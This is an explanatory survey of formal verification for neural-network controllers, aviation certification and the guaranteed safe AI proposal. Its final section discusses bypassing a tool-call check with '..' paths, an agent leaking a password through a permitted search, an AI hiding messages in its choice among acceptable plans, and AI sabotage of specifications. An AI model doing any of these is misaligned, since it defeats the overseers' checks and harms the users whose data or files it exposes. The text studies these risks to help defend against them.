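Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. To make a claimed proof checkable too, the verifier has to write a proof log that records why no counterexample exists. A small, independent program can then check the log, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the verifier. If a bug made the verifier claim a false proof, the log would fail the check.

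Suppose a verifier claims that the two-neuron network never outputs 1.5 for any x from −1 to 1. It splits the problem at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0, y equals x + 1, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

−x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≥ 1.5

Adding these conditions gives 1 ≥ 1.5, which is false. For x from 0 to 1, y equals 1, which already rules out 1.5. The log lists the two cases and, for each, the multipliers to apply to the conditions before adding them. In the first case, both multipliers are 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range from −1 to 1, does the addition with exact fractions, and looks for a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

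Omri Isac and colleagues added proof logs of this kind to Marabou in 2022 and reported that producing them took little extra time on collision-avoidance networks. The size of the logs can be a bigger problem, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A log with a million cases and 300 eight-byte multipliers per case would take up 2.4 gigabytes. Rounding can also make a multiplier slightly wrong, and the checker may then reject a proof of a true limit.

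Tools based on linear relaxation could record the slopes α and weights β they found for each branch, so that a checker could recompute the bounds without repeating the search. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

The checker can have bugs too, but it is much shorter than the verifier, and an engineer can prove it correct in a proof assistant. Checked logs would also strengthen proofs like the one for the vancomycin controller, in which Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom. But a proof assistant requires much more human work, because someone has to formalize the definitions and guide the proof. If the log describes the network in exact arithmetic, the engineer still needs a separate argument about rounding.

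### When an assumption is false

Even a checked proof depends on its assumptions about the world. Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle position, (low + high)/2. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* included a proof that the method is correct, but the proof assumed that low + high is always computed correctly. In Java, the sum can overflow and become negative if the list has 2³⁰ entries or more. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that the version in Java's library had contained this error for about nine years, until it broke someone's program.

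Systems with machine-checked proofs can fail in the same way. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about how the verified code interacted with the unverified software around it.

A controller's proof also depends on assumptions about physics, which are harder to state completely. Even the timing of the feedback can change the verdict, as it did for the pendulum in ARCH-COMP. An engineer can compare the model with recorded data, but the data may not include the conditions in which the model fails.

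### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions are easy to check during operation. If a proof covers distances from 10 to 100 metres, a monitor can check each measurement against those limits and hand control to a backup when a measurement falls outside them. The backup needs its own proof for distances outside that range.

A monitor can also test the plant model by predicting each next state and comparing the prediction with the measurement. For the plant x' = x + u, the safety filter u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − 0.05 keeps x at or below 1 if disturbances stay within ±0.05. If the system applies the largest permitted action at x = 0.6, the next state should lie between 0.70 and 0.80. If the sensor reads 0.84, the disturbance was 0.09 and the assumption is false, but the system is still safe and a backup can take over. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives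 such monitors from the model and proves them correct.

The monitor can detect the false assumption only after the system has broken the limit. At x = 1, for example, the filter requires an action of at most −0.05, but the same disturbance of 0.09 can take the state to 1.04. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep the system further from the limit, which means assuming some larger bound on the disturbance.

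A monitor also can't test an assumption about something the system hasn't yet done. If a wet road reduces a car's maximum braking, gentle braking still works as predicted. The difference appears only when the car brakes hard, perhaps in the emergency the proof was supposed to cover. Sensor errors are also hard to detect because the monitor relies on the same sensors as the controller. Detecting them usually requires an independent measurement.

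### Checking the specification

An engineer can catch some mistakes in the specification before the system runs. If someone enters a distance range as "from 100 to 10" instead of "from 10 to 100", no input satisfies it, and a sound verifier will prove any limit. Trying to prove a limit that is known to be false exposes this error. Running a few ordinary cases through the specification can reveal other errors, such as a distance in feet where the network expects metres.

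These checks can't show that the specification includes everything that matters. For example, a cruise controller that stops the car in the middle of a motorway can satisfy a rule about keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, even though it endangers the car behind. A run-time monitor wouldn't catch this either, because it checks only the conditions someone wrote down.

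## Where guarantees are used and what certification asks for

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on learned software, but its regulators still keep such software out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The learned systems closest to approval in aviation advise or alert a pilot. In other industries, some learned controllers already run equipment, but the safeguard is usually conventional software that checks their commands rather than a proof about the network.

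### Tables or networks in ACAS Xu

Researchers have tested many verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks, but aircraft do not carry these networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, explain that the system's design uses a large lookup table, and that the networks are a proposed compression of it. Tables of this kind take up about 2 gigabytes, while the networks need a few megabytes.

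The networks came from an early prototype. RTCA (2021), the US body that writes avionics standards, records that its committee was due to consider approving the finished ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, on 9 September 2020. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* still treats certification of a compressed version as a research question. This evidence suggests that the standard system uses tables and that the networks are used only in research.

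Bak and Tran also analyzed the networks in closed loop, under the favourable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once and the other aircraft flew straight. They still found encounters that end in a collision, so the proofs of limits on individual responses would not have been enough to justify using these networks.

A lookup table isn't easy to verify either. In ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, one score table combines a sub-table of about 700,000 points with another of 38 million, too many combinations to check one by one.

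### Why the usual software rules don't fit

Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level according to how bad its failure could be. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for failures with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to supply.

DO-178C, the main standard for ordinary airborne software, requires developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither works for a neural network. Developers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

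Formal proof is already accepted as evidence for hand-written software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, sets out how developers can use it in place of some tests. Regulators have no equivalent rule for neural networks yet. Such a rule would be most useful at level A, where the target failure rates are too low to establish by testing, but current guidance on learned systems stops at level C.

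These are the main documents and their status in late 2026:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | Systems that assist or cooperate with people |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
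| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Strategy from 2024, without detailed rules | Starts with fixed networks in less critical functions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, up to level C |
| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017 and revised in 2021 | Run-time assurance for complex functions |

### The European approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves products. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned parts are below level B and were trained offline by supervised learning. This excludes networks trained by reinforcement learning, though one that learned to imitate recorded commands could qualify.

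EASA's objectives for developers include "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a neural network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Developers typically support these bounds with extensive tests and statistical theory. The bounds describe performance over a range of expected inputs, not in the worst case.

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace investigated formal proof in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. They applied formal and statistical methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. They concluded that formal methods can help developers meet several of EASA's objectives, including those on robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. A developer can therefore offer a proof as evidence, but the report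 recommends no particular method, and according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), regulators still give no guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

The rules may soon cover more kinds of controller. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. EASA's proposed regulation, NPA 2025-07, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

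In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerting as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Both give pilots information, so their approval wouldn't show that EASA accepts a network that steers the aircraft.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual products and plans to derive broader standards from them. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will be for learned systems only. This restriction suits formal verification, which needs fixed weights.

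The best-documented case is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results but no formal proof.

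The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules, and recorded this in an approved "issue paper". The paper settles the method of approval for one function, but it does not show that the function is in service or that the same evidence would be enough for a controller.

The FAA also expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity, and completeness of the data. Sensitivity means how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a verifier can bound this over a whole region of inputs. Expected error and confidence are statistical, so a worst-case proof could supply only part of the evidence.

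Certification remains an open problem for more critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them.

### The joint standard

Developers would like one approval process for the US and Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards, are writing a shared one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026.

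The first edition of the standard covers only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. Developers must still carry out the usual safety assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment puts the learned part at level A or B. Reinforcement learning won't be covered until a second edition, and EUROCAE plans a report by June 2027 on what the standard lacks for covering it.

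The committee considers formal methods. EUROCAE (2025) announced a video in which Cofer discusses their use in the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's main concern is that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. A proof about the deployed network would address that concern directly.

### Run-time assurance and flight trials

ASTM F3269 describes an architecture that, like the Simplex design, surrounds a complex function, such as a learned controller, with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It does not address how to verify the network itself. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended the standard to aircraft systems in general.

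The US Air Force has used one system of this type, the ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, on F-16s since 2014. It shows that an automatic fallback can work in service, although it takes over from a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

Trials with learned controllers have added a safety pilot. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights included the first practice dogfights between an aircraft controlled by such software and a crewed F-16. Pilots on board could switch the software off, and DARPA reported that they didn't need to do so during the dogfights. Even if no pilot had taken over on any of the 21 flights, that would rule out only a takeover rate above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

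Engineers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, including Cofer, reported a flight test in 2022 that combined a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. This test was closer to the arrangement in F3269 because software monitored the network during the flight. Both trials were research demonstrations.

### Cars, medicine and industrial plants

Carmakers can use a formal rule without analyzing a network. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that includes this minimum distance to the car ahead:

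d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b₂. If these assumptions are true, the rear car can always stop without a collision.

With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 6 m/s², the required distance is 60 metres. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the distance rises to 79 metres. A proof of the rule therefore applies only if the front car brakes no harder than the chosen b₂. Mobileye says it builds the rules into its driving software. The rules can bound the decisions of a learned planner, but they don't guarantee that the cameras have detected every car.

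In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia reported a trial of a neural network that controlled insulin delivery for adults with type 1 diabetes. They had trained the network to imitate an existing controller. The 15 participants' blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller. The trial measured average performance in a small group and did not prove a dose limit like the one for the vancomycin network.

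In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a system in regular operation at Google's data centres that uses neural networks to control cooling directly. Every five minutes, the networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the best action that satisfies a list of safety constraints. The local control system checks the action again before carrying it out, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. These checks act as a run-time filter on the learned controller, but Google and DeepMind did not present a formal proof that the permitted actions keep the plant safe.

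A reinforcement learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in 2022, and the plant's owner adopted it for regular use the following year.

Industrial plants usually have separate equipment that shuts a process down if a temperature or pressure goes too high, whatever the ordinary controller commands. Power grids use protective relays, which disconnect equipment when current or voltage leaves its permitted range. Such protection limits the damage a learned controller can do, but engineers can't easily put a network in the protective system itself. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, makes no provision for neural networks in that role.

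Fink and colleagues also report that newer standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. At CERN, engineers have verified selected properties of a network for regulating a cooling tower. For example, to check whether the network can ever choose a fan speed in a given range, they ask the verifier to prove that it can't, and they want it to find a counterexample. Fink and colleagues describe such work as part of CERN's early experience with these methods, and most of their examples are studies.

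### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they have set in advance.

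The Act doesn't require a formal proof. A provider could use one as evidence of robustness, and a safety filter would fit the Act's reference to fail-safe plans. But a system can comply without any worst-case bound, so compliance doesn't imply the kind of guarantee a verifier gives. In aviation, these requirements take effect through sector rules, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07.

### Assessing a claimed guarantee

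Suppose a supplier offers a neural braking controller for a warehouse truck and claims it is "formally verified not to hit people". The more specific claim in the supporting document is that a verifier has proved that, at any speed up to 3 m/s, the network commands full braking (2 m/s²) whenever the measured distance to an obstacle is below 2.5 metres.

At 3 m/s, the truck needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop, which is 0.25 metres less than the braking threshold in the proof. That margin is too small, because the network reads the distance only every 0.1 seconds and the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres. If the sensor reads just over 2.5 metres when a person is 2.3 metres away, the network may not brake. By the next reading the person is 2 metres away, and the truck hits them at 1 m/s despite full braking. The proof about the network is correct, but the threshold should have been at least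 2.75 metres.

An assessor can find this and other gaps with six questions:

| Question | Supplier's answer | What the assessor should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which limit? | Full braking below 2.5 metres | This limits the response, while the claim concerns the outcome |
| For which conditions? | Speeds up to 3 m/s | The answer omits sensor error, slopes and people who walk towards the truck |
| On which model? | An empty truck on a dry floor | With a load that cuts braking to 1.5 m/s², the threshold has to be 3.5 metres |
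| By which tool? | A well-known verifier | The version may have bugs, and the proof may ignore rounding |
| Checked by whom? | The supplier's own engineers | Nobody independent has checked the proof |
| What happens outside the conditions? | "The operator supervises" | The operator may have no warning and no time to act |

In a paper for national aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need approval if someone independently verifies all of its output. Otherwise, the tool needs scrutiny that matches the risk. For the truck, the supplier could meet the first condition with a proof log that someone else checks.

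The assessor should also confirm that the network on the truck is the one that was verified, because suppliers often convert a network to a different number format to run it on a small computer. EASA's guidance requires developers to show that such conversions don't degrade the network's behaviour, and to reassess the evidence if the hardware changes.

The answer about supervision needs the most work. In its concept paper, EASA requires the system to warn users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act, and requires that they be trained to respond. At 3 m/s, the truck covers 2.5 metres in less than a second, so a warning to the operator would come too late. The supplier therefore needs an automatic fallback, and separate evidence that the fallback works when the network's proof doesn't apply.

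Even a perfect fallback can't stop a truck travelling at full speed in time if someone steps out one metre ahead of it. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the truck can stop within a metre only if it is travelling at about 1.8 m/s or less. The warehouse has to set a lower speed limit in aisles where people could step out this close to a truck.

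## Language models and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. General-purpose models also write code and call tools, other programs that can, for example, send an email or delete a file. Engineers can guarantee the format of a model's output and limit the tool calls that leave the system. Like a safety filter, both methods work without analyzing the network. Neither bounds what happens after someone reads the text or a tool carries out the call.

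### Forcing the output into a format

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. In grammar-constrained decoding, a second program works out before the draw which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's probability zero.

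Suppose a shop's assistant must write "refund=", then a whole number from 0 to 50, then an end marker. If it happens to draw "5" and then "0", the steps look like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund= | "80" 50%, "Sure" 30%, "4" 12%, "5" 8% | "4", "5" | "4" 60%, "5" 40% |
| refund=5 | "5" 60%, "0" 30%, end 10% | "0", end | "0" 75%, end 25% |
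| refund=50 | "0" 90%, end 10% | end | end 100% |

Every permitted token leaves a text that can still be completed to a valid output, so the completable texts form an invariant set. This guarantees a valid output from any network if generation is allowed to finish. If a length limit stops the model after "refund=", the output is invalid.

For a format this simple, an engineer can list in advance which tokens are permitted in each situation. Nested formats, such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, also require a record of which brackets are still open.

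An output can have a valid format and still be false or harmful. The output "refund=50" is valid whether the shop owes the customer 50 or nothing. Here the model's first choice was 80, which a person might have recognized as an error, and the mask replaced it with a more plausible number. If the format includes a field for free text, "take 2 tablets" and "take 20 tablets" are both valid. Banning particular words doesn't help much, because the model can give the same advice in other words. A grammar can ensure that the brackets in code match, but not that the program works as intended.

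### Checking tool calls

A language model calls a tool by writing a message that names the tool and its inputs, and an ordinary program carries out the request. An engineer can add a rule check between the model and that program. If every call must pass the check, the rules bound which actions the system sends, whatever the model writes. The check can be a short hand-written program, which is far easier to verify than the network.

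The rules have to be complete, however. Suppose an agent may delete files only in the folder /work/temp, and the check tests whether the file's path starts with "/work/temp/". This path passes:

/work/temp/../../home/report

But ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to /home/report. The check has to work out the final location before applying the rule. Even a correct rule for the delete tool doesn't protect the file if the agent can also run scripts, since a script can delete the same file.

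Other limits concern sequences of calls. A rule that caps each payment at £100 allows fifty payments of £100, so the check needs a running total. Leaks are harder to prevent. An agent that has read a password can include it in a web search, which is a permitted call. Blocking all searches once the agent has read anything confidential would prevent this leak, but it would also stop a lot of useful work.

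These rules limit responses but not their effects. For example, an email to a permitted address can still contain false instructions, and bounding what the recipient does with them would require a model of the recipient.

### What has been verified inside language systems

One benchmark in the verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues call safeNLP, comes from language processing. Its small text classifiers made up two-fifths of the regular track in 2025. They recognize questions that a chatbot should handle with care, such as requests for medical advice.

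A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The classifier takes these 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden units and two output scores, which gives it 30 × 128 + 128 × 2 = 4,096 weights, not counting constants. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every embedding in a box.

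These proofs don't cover the language model that produces the embeddings. A new rewording of a sentence may have an embedding outside the box, and most points inside the box don't correspond to any sentence. A guarantee about sentences would require bounding the language model's output for every rewording.

That model is usually a transformer, the type of network behind today's general-purpose models. Of the competition's tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are described as supporting transformers. The competition's main transformer benchmark consists of image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the benchmark's instances unresolved in 2025. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these classifiers.

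Transformers are also harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size because they use attention, which averages values from different positions in the text with weights that depend on the input and add up to 1. If two positions both hold the value 1, their average is 1 whatever the weights are. But if the scores that determine the weights can each vary between −1 and 1, each weight can lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. Interval propagation doesn't use the constraint that the weights add up to 1, so it bounds the average between 0.24 and 1.76. Better relaxations give tighter bounds, but the remaining error can accumulate because a large model repeats attention in dozens of layers.

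The set of inputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. Even a perfect verifier would need a definition of the outputs to exclude.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which avoids verifying the network. A world model describes the possible effects of the AI's output, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the output meets the specification according to the world model. These three parts correspond to the plant model, the specification and the argument in the cruise-control example, but the proposal is meant to extend to far more capable systems.

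Suppose an AI system plans the next hour of a power grid's operation. The world model describes the generators, the lines and the range of possible demand, and the specification requires every line to stay below its rated current. If the verifier can prove that the plan meets this requirement, the grid follows it. Otherwise a conventional backup controller takes over. The AI can be any neural network, since the proof concerns only its plan.

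Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
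| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search that would eventually cover every input | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

By this scale, the proofs for small neural controllers have a strong verifier and a specification of intermediate strength.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. In a comment, Martinez Suñe objects to critics who describe the proposal as a promise of zero failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A property proved for the model then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The value of ε has to come from data or knowledge of the system, since the verifier can't determine it.

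*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by co-author Nora Ammann, defends and refines the proposal. Ammann suggests verifying the system's behavior for one short period at a time and switching to a backup if the proof for the next period isn't ready. She also considers an AI that hides messages in its choice between acceptable answers. If 1,024 grid plans meet the specification, the choice of plan can carry 10 bits of information. To limit this, she would require a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the grid, the engineer would have to add rules that leave only one acceptable plan.

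### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Ammann's main opponents, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, doubt that anyone can build the world models the proposal requires. Much of the argument concerns machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues list one that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a realistic early application.

Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

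Ammann replies that a guarantee needs only an over-approximation. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. With 10 viral proteins and about 3,000 human surface proteins, there are about 30,000 pairs to check. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

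The number of pairs is manageable, but each one needs a sound bound on how two flexible molecules interact. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies here too, since he points to the quantum chemistry involved. Ammann acknowledges that the full biosecurity system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. It is much easier to prove that the machine does this, because it only has to compare sequences and resist tampering. The guarantee covers the machine's response, but the board still has to judge, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

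Dalrymple and colleagues also make two general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This makes the assumptions easier to audit, though they may still be false. The second is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This inference seems weak, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might accept, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way.

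People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For a pedestrian, the set might include every path at up to 3 m/s, and a robot can keep away from all of them. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the set of everything the person might do includes harmful acts, so the verifier would reject every answer. Narrowing the set requires predicting how the answer will affect the reader.

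### Whether harm can be specified

The critics' other main objection is that nobody can define harm precisely enough. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a capable optimizer may exploit the difference between that measure and actual harm. Suppose the specification for the power grid limits each household outage to one hour. A plan could satisfy it by repeatedly cutting off a street's power for 59 minutes and restoring it for one.

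Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to find such gaps, for instance by generating cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. Ammann adds that a specification can be stricter than necessary and needn't capture everything people value, because it only has to identify states the system must not enter. Both suggestions would help with the grid, where an engineer can recognize a bad plan and add a rule against it.

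Ammann concedes that the guaranteed safe AI approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas with a solid scientific basis. Limiting the proposal to such areas answers the critics' doubts about its feasibility.

Hatfield-Dodds complains about this in his comment on her reply. He says advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are needed, but rely on closed, well-understood domains to show that they are possible. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that protecting critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for the general-purpose models people use now.

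Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. If such bounds are possible only in closed domains, this rule would prohibit all general-purpose systems.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in critical industries to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such checks. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applications part of the programme.

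ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialized AI systems to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to the tools, which are meant to help groups of AI agents write models and proofs.

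ARIA then dropped its second call for projects on physical systems and moved the applications work to cybersecurity. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on checking powerful AI in this way has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI.

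According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is still accepting applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the next deadline as 31 October 2026, with £2.5 to £3.5 million for each team.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to a failure to model the physical world. But the cancelled call might have tested the critics' main claim. The earlier projects, which ARIA is funding to completion, may still provide some evidence. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. In describing this project, ARIA has so far mentioned models and promising applications, but no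 guarantee for a working supply chain.

The modelling problem is much smaller in cybersecurity. To prove that a program has no bugs of a certain type, an engineer mainly needs the rules of its programming language and a list of what an attacker can do. Both are much easier to write down than the biology of infection.

### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs of software used to require too much expert work for most projects. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. But the result can be worth the effort. In a US military research programme that ended in 2017, expert attackers failed to break into a helicopter's verified flight-control software.

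AI is making these proofs easier to produce. Ammann reports that, on a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used a general-purpose model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. They proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original.

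An engineer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, since a small checking program can reject a wrong one. But the checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. For example, a program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy the zlib property. The property also doesn't cover corrupted files sent by an attacker, because no compressor produced them. Further specifications could cover both cases, but only if someone thinks of them.

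As proofs get cheaper, the specification and the model therefore make up a larger share of a project's cost. Suppose that proofs account for 90% of the cost, and the specification and the model for the other 10%. Even if AI made the proofs free, the project would still cost a tenth as much as before. That would be a large saving for seL4, whose specification concerns only software. For the DNA machine, the biological model could account for almost all the cost, so cheaper proofs would save little.

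AI can also help write specifications and models. Ammann expects that AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and look for contradictions, but she wants people to review the results, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate sabotage could otherwise make the guarantee wrong without anyone noticing. Her 2026 plan treats this review as a separate research problem. It also lists as unsolved the problem of how a buyer can be sure that a proof refers to the system they received.

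Another use of AI is to replace a network with a program that is easier to verify. Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and his group then proved in the language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition, unlike most tasks people give to language models.

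AI-written proofs could strengthen the rule checks on tool calls sooner than they could verify a language model. A proof could show that an agent can reach tools only through the check, and that the check applies its rules exactly as written. In the file example, it could also show that no path the check allows leads out of /work/temp, once someone has specified how the file system interprets "..". The engineer would still have to decide which files the agent may delete.
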